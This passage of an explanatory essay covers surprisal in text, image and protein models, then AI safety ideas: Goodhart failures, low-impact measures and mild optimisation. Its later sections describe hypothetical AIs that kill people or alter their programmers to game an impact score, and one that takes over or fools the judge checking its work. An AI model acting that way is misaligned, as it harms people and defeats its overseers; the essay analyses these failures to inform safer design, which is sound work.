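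Zhang and colleagues then built selective sampling, a method very close to Yudkowsky's rule. It favours texts with a high total probability but rejects any whose probability is beyond the peak. The rejection step removes less than 0.5% of random samples. Raters judged the method's texts worse than those from every other method they tested, including nucleus, top-k and temperature sampling.

They suggest two reasons. One is that a text's total surprisal misses something readers care about. In their study, raters comparing texts with the same total probability clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from pure sampling. A text can reach a given total with moderately likely words throughout, or with a few bizarre words among very predictable ones.

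The other reason is that they used the same cutoff for every prompt. For some prompts nearly all samples fell below the cutoff, while for others it removed almost half and left the worse ones. As with the coin tosses, the cutoff should depend on the entropy, which here differs from prompt to prompt. An AI would also need to look at where in the text the surprise occurs.

### Locally typical sampling

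Clara Meister and colleagues proposed a method in *Locally Typical Sampling* that compares surprisal with entropy separately at each word. They based it on the idea that people try to communicate efficiently without being misunderstood, and so avoid words that carry much more or much less information than a listener would expect from the context.

To choose the next word, the method takes four steps:

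1. Compute the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next words.
2. Rank the words by how close their surprisal is to that entropy.
3. Starting with the closest, keep words until their probabilities add up to a set amount, called τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of the words it kept and draw one of them.

Suppose the text so far is "The council built the bridge from" and the next word is "timber", "steel", "stone" or "rope", with the same probabilities as the four footbridge designs. The entropy of the next word is 1.75 bits.

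| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Distance from entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| steel | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| timber | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| stone | 1/8 | 3 | 1.25 |
| rope | 1/8 | 3 | 1.25 |

If τ is 0.5, the method keeps "steel" and "timber". If τ is 0.2, "steel" is enough on its own, so the method always writes "steel" and never the most probable word. Nucleus sampling, by contrast, always keeps the most probable word.

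The method still picks the likely word when there is only one sensible choice. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The likely word has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, which is closer to the entropy than the other word's surprisal. An AI using this method could still say that 7 times 8 is 56. The entry on conservatism needed an exception for such cases, but here the exception follows from the arithmetic.

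Meister and colleagues tested the method on stories written by a version of GPT-2 and news summaries written by another model, BART. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts from 1 to 5. The standard error was about 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

| Text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
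| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Beam search, size 5 | not tested | 4.35 |

These scores are almost equal. Locally typical sampling had the highest rating for stories, but by no more than the standard error, and beam search had the highest for summaries. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of τ, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling repeated more.

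The setting that most often excludes the most probable word, τ = 0.2, also scored lower for stories on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of machine text resembles human text. Locally typical sampling scored 0.78 with that setting and 0.96 with τ = 0.95. For summaries, the lower setting scored 0.72. The method works, but these tests give little reason to think it works because it leaves out the most probable word.

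Truncated sampling also removes very unlikely words, and that may matter more. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur in that context. Their explanation for why truncated sampling works involves only the unlikely tokens.

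### When the bad texts are excluded

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, defended searching for the most probable text, which is usually called "MAP decoding". They showed that even a perfectly trained model's most probable text can be terrible because of small flaws in its training data.

The more ways there are to do a task well, the smaller the fraction of bad training examples needed to make a bad text the most probable one. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts for a scientific paper, all equally likely, but a small fraction of the training examples have one of ten bad texts instead, such as an empty page or a copy of the input. Each good abstract has a minute probability, while the bad examples are concentrated on just ten texts, so a bad text becomes the most probable if the bad fraction is above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good abstracts, the bad fraction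 would have to exceed a third.

Yoshida and colleagues call such bad texts low-entropy distractors. They ran exact searches on several models and found results that fit this explanation. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese-to-English translation model and for 70.7% of prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. In two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. As source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but much more slowly than that of any single good translation.

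They then searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, in the translation model and a story model. When the length allowed a complete sentence, these texts were nearly always fluent and relevant. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found a hint of this. On about half of their test sentences, the most probable translation of the same length as the human one scored 37.9 BLEU, while beam search scored 37.0.

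Even with the length fixed, LLaMA's most probable text sometimes repeated the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues used a classifier to steer an approximate search away from bad outputs. The resulting texts were more probable than those from ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better.

This is good evidence that low surprisal alone doesn't make a text bad. But the approach depends on someone knowing which kinds of bad text to exclude, which is the burrito problem again. Fixing the length rules out empty translations but still allows copies of the source sentence, and excluding those may leave some other kind of bad text. The fixed-length texts were also very short. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the length at 30 tokens, the most probable texts were still repetitive.

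The most probable text is sometimes much better than a random sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1/10 chance of being misspelt. A random story from the collection has ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. Yet the most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. There are many ways to misspell a story, so each misspelt version has little probability.

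### Sharpening towards likely text

Mistakes in mathematics may be scattered in a similar way, which would be a reason to favour a model's likelier answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether this improves reasoning. They raised the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. The resulting "power distribution" still allows many different texts but shifts probability towards the likelier ones.

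Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. In the example "The bridge is", the probability of "closed" is 44%. The power distribution with α = 2 raises this to 55%, because "closed" is the most likely complete text. The equivalent temperature, 0.5, lowers it from 44% to 38%, because "very" is the more likely first word. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where an obvious first step can lead to many weak continuations and a less obvious one to a single strong solution.

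Nobody can compute the power distribution over all texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their algorithm writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then compares the two versions' probabilities, with a correction for how likely the rewriting was to produce each one. The algorithm accepts the new version if the comparison favours it, and only some of the time otherwise. It builds a long answer in blocks, revising many times as it goes.

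Karan and Du tested their method on three models, with tasks in mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. They compared the results with reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding correct answers. They report that their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming and general instructions, without additional training. Its answers also stayed more varied than those produced after reinforcement learning.

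This does not mean that the most probable text is best, because the method samples from a sharpened distribution rather than searching for its peak. With α = 4, a value often used for this method, the biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time behaves like one that lands heads 96.7% of the time. A typical run of 100 tosses then has a surprisal of about 55 bits under the original probabilities. That is far below the 88 bits typical without sharpening and close to the 51.5 bits of the most probable run, all heads. But only about 4% of the sharpened runs are all heads. Sharpening can therefore take an AI well outside the typical set even though it rarely chooses the least surprising outcome.

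Researchers have since tried to make the revisions more efficient. Another paper with the main title *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) rewrites from points where the next token has high entropy, since these are likely to be real decisions, and reports better reasoning. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates revisions at uncertain points.

In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reported a less favourable result. It applied the original method, with α = 4, to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

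| Problems | Greedy | Standard sampling | Sharpened sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Sharpening beat standard sampling on the 30 newer problems but not on the 90 older ones, and it was never clearly better than greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A variant that revised only selected positions did not raise accuracy. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 24.17% of the problems at least once, compared with 30% for standard sampling.

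This result comes from one small model on a hard test, so it doesn't refute Karan and Du. But it shows that the repetition Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 can still occur when a method pushes a newer model towards likely text.

### Which tasks punish the mode

The most probable text tends to be good when a task has few acceptable answers and the answer is short. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. For the tuned versions, the prompts whose most probable output was empty were generally open-ended. Beam search worked well for summaries, which have to stick to an article, but searching for likely text in stories and other free writing quickly led to repetition.

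The effect of choosing likelier text also depends on whether bad outputs are scattered across many different texts or concentrated in a few. Choosing likelier text removes scattered mistakes, such as random misspellings, but makes concentrated ones, such as an empty page or a copied prompt, more common. An AI's builders may not know which kind its mistakes are. For example, if every footbridge in the training data had the same design flaw, the most probable design would likely have it too.

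Long reasoning falls between these cases. It may have only one correct answer, but the working can be written in a huge number of ways, and a model can get stuck in a loop before it reaches the answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes self-consistency, in which a model samples several complete solutions and returns the most common answer instead of looking for the most probable working. This estimates the mode of the final answers rather than of whole texts, much like counting the heads in a series of coin tosses and ignoring their order. The paper reports that such methods lose accuracy with greedy decoding, because every attempt then follows the same path and there are no different answers to choose between.

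## The most probable images and protein designs

Image models, like language models, can give very high probability to things nobody would want. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, and higher still to blocks of a single colour. Likelihood here means the probability or density a model assigns to an example, so high likelihood means low surprisal. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The cause matters for the rule about surprise, because a better model might fix an error in the model but could not change a general property of large spaces.

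### What an image model computes

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A density model assigns a probability density to each such list. Training adjusts the model to raise the average log-density of the training images. Total probability must stay at 1, so raising the density in one place lowers it in others, and one might expect unfamiliar images to have very low density. Some researchers had therefore proposed using density models as filters. For example, a system that recognises animals could refuse to classify any image whose density was too low.

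Nalisnick and colleagues mainly studied a model called Glow, which uses a reversible transformation to turn an image into another list of 3,072 numbers. Training makes the lists from real images resemble draws from a Gaussian distribution. The log-density of an image is the log-density of its list under the Gaussian, plus a correction for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around that image.

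They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, the collection of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothes. The table gives the average surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal in bits divided by its number of pixel values.

| Training images | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
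| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | New FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

The gap between the photographs and the house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image, summed over 3,072 values. Yet the model never produces a house number when it generates images at random.

The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

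Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much the two collections vary. Both have about the same average image, but pixel values in the house numbers stay closer to that average. They say the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, much as a design with very small deviations sits near the centre of the thousand-dimensional Gaussian. If this explanation is right, moving every pixel towards middle grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both collections. But the derivation relies on a rough approximation and applies strictly only to a simplified Glow model, in which the stretching term is the same for every image.

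### The typicality test

A filter that rejects only low densities would let all the house numbers through. In 2019 most of the same team proposed a filter that works in both directions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a batch of images has about the surprisal that a typical batch would have:

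1. Compute the surprisal of every training image and take the average. This is an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Take images from the same collection that played no part in training. Draw many random batches from them, and record how far each batch's average surprisal is from the estimate.
3. Find the distance that 99% of these batches stay within, and use it as the threshold.
4. Compute the average surprisal of the new batch. Flag the batch if it is further from the estimate than the threshold, whether above or below.

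With the 2018 figures for CIFAR-10, the estimate in step 1 would be 3.386 bits per dimension. A batch of house-number images at 2.389 would be almost one bit lower, so the test would flag it as too unsurprising. Step 1 could also use images that the model generates, but the team detected unfamiliar images much better with the training images.

The table shows how often the test flagged batches of different sizes. In the first row, a perfect test would flag nothing.

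| Model and training images | Images tested | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

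The test needs batches because the surprisals of individual images overlap. This is a problem when an AI designs only one bridge. If the design has many independent parts, surprisal can be averaged over them, as it can over a hundred coin tosses. But if most of the parts depend on a few early choices, a single design might be as hard to judge as a single image.

Larger batches don't help distinguish two collections that have the same average surprisal. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of celebrities' faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average surprisal closer to the entropy estimate than new faces did. No threshold on the distance from that estimate could then reject the CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and lorries while accepting the faces. A run of 70 heads followed by 30 tails likewise passes a surprisal test, despite its unusual order.

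### Errors in the model

The typicality test assumes that a house number could be drawn, though very rarely, from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, just as a run of tosses could come up 100 heads. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the gap between a model's typical set and its region of highest density. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the test's assumption. They think that no number of draws from a collection of animals and vehicles would produce a house number. If so, the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong.

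A tiny error can make impossible images more probable than real ones. Suppose there are a million real images, all equally likely, and 10,000 impossible ones. If a model takes 1% of the probability from the real images and divides it equally among the impossible ones, each impossible image becomes about 1% more probable than each real one, although the model still generates real images 99% of the time. The average surprisal of a real image rises only from 19.93 to 19.95 bits, so the usual measure of a model's quality would barely change. With only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more probable than each real image.

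Yoshida and colleagues explained empty translations in the same way, but blamed flaws in the training data rather than errors in learning. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suggest that far fewer combinations of pixels may make a smooth image, such as a picture of a house number, than a textured one.

They also object to treating the typical set as special. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set of 100-toss sequences leaves out 100 heads but includes 75 heads followed by 25 tails. Swapping these two sequences keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability, because 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as the sequence it replaces. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no reason to exclude the mode.

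### Changing the coordinates

Even a model without errors might not help. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it is described. But a reversible change of description can give each point almost any density. This is the problem with coordinates from the bridge footing example, and it arises only for continuous quantities. One such change makes the density the same everywhere, so that neither a low-density filter nor the typicality test can tell any image from any other. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of description can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

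In their example, almost all of the pixels are black, in slightly different shades. About one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person looking at the result picks out the white pixels, but both filters accept those and flag the grey ones, which look almost black. The black pixels are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the region that holds the white ones, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001.

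Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in a ratio of two densities. The filter divides an image's density under the model by its density under a second, "background" distribution, representing what anomalies might look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. But someone has to guess in advance how anomalies are distributed, just as trainers who want an AI to avoid every way of poisoning a burrito have to guess what those ways are.

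### Which experiments bear on the dispute

The typicality test can succeed even when the model's likelihoods are wrong. If a model wrongly gives house numbers too much likelihood, their surprisal will still be far below the training average, and the test will flag them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make this point and recommend such tests as corrections for a model's errors.

They also tested what happens if the two collections do overlap. They treated one Glow model as the true distribution, which made its densities correct by definition, and trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fit those images less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the first, but it was better at distinguishing celebrities' faces from them. Given one generated image and one face, it assigned the higher likelihood to the generated image 98% of the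 time, compared with 96% for the true distribution. This shows that a worse model can make a better detector, which is a problem for defining anomalies by the true distribution. It doesn't show that house numbers are impossible draws from CIFAR-10, an assumption they call untestable.

Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of relying on whether two collections of images overlap, because this depends on details that nobody would notice by eye. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes every image possible under both.

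Two other results support the view that the models are at fault. In the letters row of the table above, the VAE caught almost every batch, Glow caught most of them once batches were large enough, and PixelCNN caught almost none. All three were trained on the same images of clothes, so the differences must come from the models. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also trained a version of PixelCNN to give low density to unfamiliar images as well as high density to familiar ones, and its likelihoods for familiar images stayed high. A model can therefore describe its training data well without favouring strange images, although this remedy again requires someone to supply examples of what to avoid.

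However, three different kinds of model and an average of five models all made the same mistake, so it is not due to randomness in training, though it could be a bias they all share.

An AI can only measure surprise with the model it has. If that model assigns house numbers 3,300 bits less surprisal than real photographs, a search for the least surprising picture of an animal will go wrong whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters more for how to fix the problem. If the errors come from the model, better training might one day make it safe to choose the least surprising picture, but the example with a million images suggests that nobody could confirm this by checking how well the model describes ordinary data.

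### Steering towards high density

All of these studies scored images that already existed. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, instead generated images of unusually high density. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the model normally starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, adding a little fresh randomness each time.

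Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation that, under certain conditions, turns a partly noisy image into the most probable clean image it could have come from. Solving it for real images would take far too much computation, so they used a simpler version that is exact only for Gaussian data. Their method generates an image in the usual way until the noise falls to a chosen level, then continues without adding more randomness. This level controls how much the method favours likelihood over variety.

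The method is not guaranteed to find the mode, but it gets much closer than ordinary generation does. In tests on a model trained on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the method's image when all of them started from the same noisy image. This was true at each of the several noise levels tested.

They then looked at larger images, using models trained on faces, churches and a wide range of objects. The results depended on when the randomness stopped.

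| Noise left when the randomness stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| High | Blank images |
| Moderate | Cartoon-like drawings |
| Low | Blurry images |

The training collections contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good image generator should avoid regions of both very high and very low density. Earlier work had credited some diffusion models' success to avoiding low-density images, so together the findings resemble the two halves of Yudkowsky's advice.

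They also blurred 192 photographs of faces at six strengths and compared them with the originals. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, which they measured by the size of its PNG file. PNG compresses images without losing detail, so an even patch of sky takes up less space than a patch of grass. The correlation is partly a result of the design, because blurring both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood. It might be weaker among unblurred photographs.

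Likelihood is linked to simplicity because every detail that could easily have been different adds surprisal. A textured image has many such details, and a blank image has almost none. Empty translations and looping stories are also easy to compress, so text and images with very high likelihood are often simple or repetitive. For a bridge, that might mean a bare slab without railings or drainage, if the AI's description of a design lists every fitting. Simplicity is often good in engineering, but an AI that minimises surprisal would leave out railings because they come in many styles, whether or not the bridge is better without them.

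### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so a model can learn to predict proteins much as a language model predicts text. Biologists use such models to look for useful changes to existing proteins. According to *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024), proteins that a model rates as more likely tend to be fitter, meaning that they do better at whatever an experiment measures.

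*ProtLingo* (2026) scores a mutation with a common method, which compares the log-probabilities that the model gives to the new and original amino acids at the mutated position. If the original has a probability of 0.2 and the replacement has 0.05, the replacement is 2 bits more surprising, which lowers its score. Researchers then check whether these scores rank mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements do. On ProteinGym, a large collection of such measurements, an older model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a rank correlation of 0.373, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Choosing likelier mutations is therefore better than choosing at random, but likelihood misses much of what makes a protein work.

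Part of a mutation's score has little to do with the particular protein. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) compared the general preferences of dozens of model configurations for each amino acid. The preferences were almost identical, with a typical correlation of 0.995 between two configurations. They also correlated at 0.993 with how often each amino acid appears in UniProt, a database of known proteins. So a mutation may score better partly because the new amino acid is common in proteins generally.

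These correlations come from scoring small changes to proteins, so they don't show what a search for the most probable protein would find. It might find a chain as atypical as 100 heads in the coin tosses. Leucine is the most common amino acid, at about one in ten, so if a model used only the overall frequencies, its most probable chain of any given length would be pure leucine. Real models also use the surrounding sequence, which could prevent this or favour some other repetitive chain.

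## Why a safety measure should not be driven to its limit

The faults of the most probable texts and images are examples of a general problem with searching for extremes. The same problem arises with measures that designers add for safety, including surprisal.

### How a hard search goes wrong

Suppose an AI looks for the lightest footbridge it can find. Light bridges tend to sway more, so the search unintentionally favors bridges that sway. If both qualities follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the AI compares a million designs, the lightest will be about 4.9 standard deviations lighter than average and will typically sway about 2.4 standard deviations more than average. If pedestrians feel unsafe when sway is more than 2 standard deviations above average, only 2.3% of all designs would feel unsafe, but about 69% of such searches would return a design that does.

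Yudkowsky described this mechanism in his entry on mild optimisation. The mechanism doesn't require measurement error, since the AI really does find the lightest bridge.

When the measure does contain errors, a hard search tends to find them too. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four ways this can happen:

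- **Regressional:** The measure is only partly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get a worse team than the players' heights suggest.
- **Extremal:** The search leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated.
- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
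- **Adversarial:** Another agent manipulates the measure.

Extremal failures are hard to anticipate because a mild search may not reveal them. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings of GPT-2's texts rose with the texts' probability over most of the range and then fell. Someone who had seen only the less probable texts would have concluded that more probable text is always better.

In principle, an AI with a good enough probability distribution could foresee such failures. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an AI can use a distribution to foresee the problems with a proposal when a search has optimised that proposal to score well under the same distribution. An AI that minimises its own surprisal runs this kind of search.

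### The least possible impact

Another way to restrain an AI is to tell it to change the world as little as possible while doing its task. The reference page *low impact* supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can measure the distance between any two outcomes. A plan's impact is then the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome if the AI had done nothing.

If we told an AI to cure cancer with the least possible impact, it might find several ways to improve its score:

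- The cure would lower the death rate, so the AI could kill enough people to bring it back up.
- Its programmers would react to the cure, so the AI could alter them to behave as if it had done nothing.
- Its later actions would disturb the weather, so the AI could build a system to control the weather.
- Other things would change too, so the AI could spread across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state.

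Yudkowsky gives two similar examples in his list of principles. In one, the AI cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies. In the other, it freezes the whole universe in whatever state the AI's designers defined as having minimum impact. An ordinary cure would be much better than any of these plans, but its measured impact would be higher.

The weather can also cause the opposite failure. Even a small action eventually changes the movement of air all over the world. If the measure counts all these changes, every plan may have about the same enormous impact, and the penalty would then give the AI no reason to avoid deliberately causing a hurricane.

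Arbital's *Mild optimization* recommends that the AI get its impact fairly low and then stop. An AI that keeps searching for ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its measured impact is much more likely to find a flaw in the measure. Searching that hard would be safe if the measure were perfect, but the page advises designers to assume that each part of a system might have a flaw, and to make the other parts safe anyway.

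Yudkowsky applies similar caution to making an AI's reasoning easy to understand. He wants its solutions to have fairly short descriptions in concepts its operators use, but not the shortest possible ones. He doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that the solution with the shortest description can be harmful. In the footbridge example, "Fill in the stream" is shorter than a description of almost any bridge, and everyone would understand it. Filling in the stream would let pedestrians cross, but it might also flood the houses upstream.

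But aiming for an ordinary amount isn't always right either. *low impact* considers an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. We would want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, rather than release an amount typical for a shutdown. Radioactivity is harmful in itself, so less is better, although an AI could still do damage by going to absurd lengths to contain the last few atoms. Surprisal, however, is only a stand-in for danger, so a plan with a surprisal of 10 bits isn't necessarily safer than one with 50.

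### The most likely burrito

In March 2016, while discussing the burrito problem, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could safely maximise a probability. In *To me, the most natural way*, Christiano (2016) suggested giving the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which he distinguished from the most burrito-like thing.

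Yudkowsky thought this might not be the same as learning a conservative concept. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and some of the negative ones are stale. The AI might then maximise the probability by removing every trace of staleness, or by going further in that direction than any normal burrito. Or it might learn to predict how people classify burritos, and then make a weird object whose appearance somehow makes them certain it's a burrito.

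He accepted that considering many possible meanings might solve the problem, since one of them could be that a burrito can't be too fresh. But he pointed out that the option with the highest overall probability might not fit every meaning well. Suppose the AI gives one meaning a weight of 99% and another 1%. An ordinary burrito has a probability of 0.97 under both, so its overall probability is 0.97. A strange object has a probability of 0.999 under the first meaning and zero under the second, so its overall probability is about 0.989. The AI would make the strange object, even though the second meaning rules it out.

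Christiano replied a few days later that it depends on who judges the result. He had little hope that an AI would generalise from examples as intended. He preferred to define a burrito as anything a separate evaluation process would accept, given enough time. An AI that could recognise definite burritos would then earn a high reward by making them, so its designers could leave it to learn caution for itself.

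Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed that the AI couldn't take over the judge or fool it with poisons unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano thought the key question was how powerful the judge had to be. If it checked only about 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources on each check as the AI used to make each burrito. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the AI would probably be enough, but he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that would let the judge succeed.

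A strong independent judge could make maximising much safer. The rule about surprise doesn't include one, because the AI measures surprise with its own probabilities.

### One bad score among a million

Suppose an AI has found a million ordinary plans with surprisals between 40 and 60 bits, and one bizarre plan. The bizarre plan should have a surprisal of several hundred bits, but an error in the AI's model gives it a surprisal of 10. An AI that minimises surprisal will choose it. If the AI instead picks uniformly at random from all the plans under 60 bits, it will choose the bizarre plan about one time in a million.

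Every plan on the AI's list must have an equal chance of being chosen. The bizarre plan's surprisal of 10 bits means a probability of 1 in 1,024, while the million ordinary plans have a combined probability of less than one in a million. (The rest of the probability belongs to plans the AI hasn't found.) If the AI drew from its list in proportion to the model's probabilities, it would choose the bizarre plan more than 99.9% of the time.

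The AI could also reject any plan with a surprisal below, say, 35 bits. This would exclude the bizarre plan however the AI chose, which is a practical reason to be suspicious of very unsurprising plans. But the cutoff wouldn't help if the error had given the plan a surprisal of 50 bits.

Minimising also becomes more dangerous as the search gets larger. Suppose each plan the AI considers has a one-in-a-million chance of being bizarre and having this kind of error.

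| Plans compared | Chance that minimising picks a bizarre plan | Chance that an equal draw picks one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.0001% |

An AI that minimises surprisal might therefore pass every test with a small search and then fail almost every time with a large one. Demski and Garrabrant compare random choice to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. The apple we pick is very likely to be fine, even if we can't guarantee that any particular apple in the heap is.

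A random draw has the drawback of ignoring quality. But if the AI instead picks the plan with the highest quality score from those under 60 bits, it is again searching for an extreme, and any errors in the quality score become dangerous in the same way.

### The dark room

Some researchers think that living things avoid surprise in general. According to the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms survive by minimising free energy, an upper limit on the surprisal of what they sense. An obvious objection is that an animal could minimise surprise by staying in a dark room.

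Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the animal's model leads it to expect. An animal that expects a rich environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves because they have evolved to expect such conditions.

Thornton objects that almost any behaviour could then count as avoiding surprise. He imagines four robots that film football matches. Each robot sees a pink blob in the corner of its image and tries to reduce its surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently.

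| Robot | Basis for its probabilities | Response to the blob |
|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light and solid objects | Moves around to sharpen the blob's edges, and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | Statistics of the image itself | Does nothing, because a blob is unsurprising |
| MIN3 | Local texture | Wanders around until it finds a tartan flag to look at |
| MIN4 | Events in the real world | Realises that the blob is a pink elephant, and flees |

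Clark replies that if robots like these had to compete to survive, selection would favour the ones with a suitable measure of surprise. Friston adds that for any environment, one model will have the lowest average free energy. Thornton still thinks surprise is always relative to an observer's interpretation.

Friston's reply may explain why animals don't stay in dark rooms, but it is less reassuring about an AI. Evolution has tested an animal's expectations over many generations, while an AI's designers have to choose or train its base distribution. If they get it wrong, the AI could follow the rule about surprise perfectly and still behave like the robot that goes looking for a tartan flag.

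### Agents that learned to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that minimise surprise and tested them in video games and simulations. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning. After each action, the following happens:

1. The agent observes the new state of its environment.
2. A simple statistical model, fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in that episode, gives the new state a probability.
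3. The agent receives the logarithm of this probability as its reward, so familiar states earn more.
4. The model adds the new state to its data, and the agent uses the updated model when it chooses its next action.

With no other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. They cleared rows of blocks because a nearly empty board stays more predictable than one that is filling up. They did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained directly to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs.

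These environments become disordered unless the agent intervenes. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where less happens unless the agent acts. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same kind of agent in a maze where nothing else moved and in a game where the player catches butterflies that fly at random. Both teams also trained agents to seek surprise or novelty.

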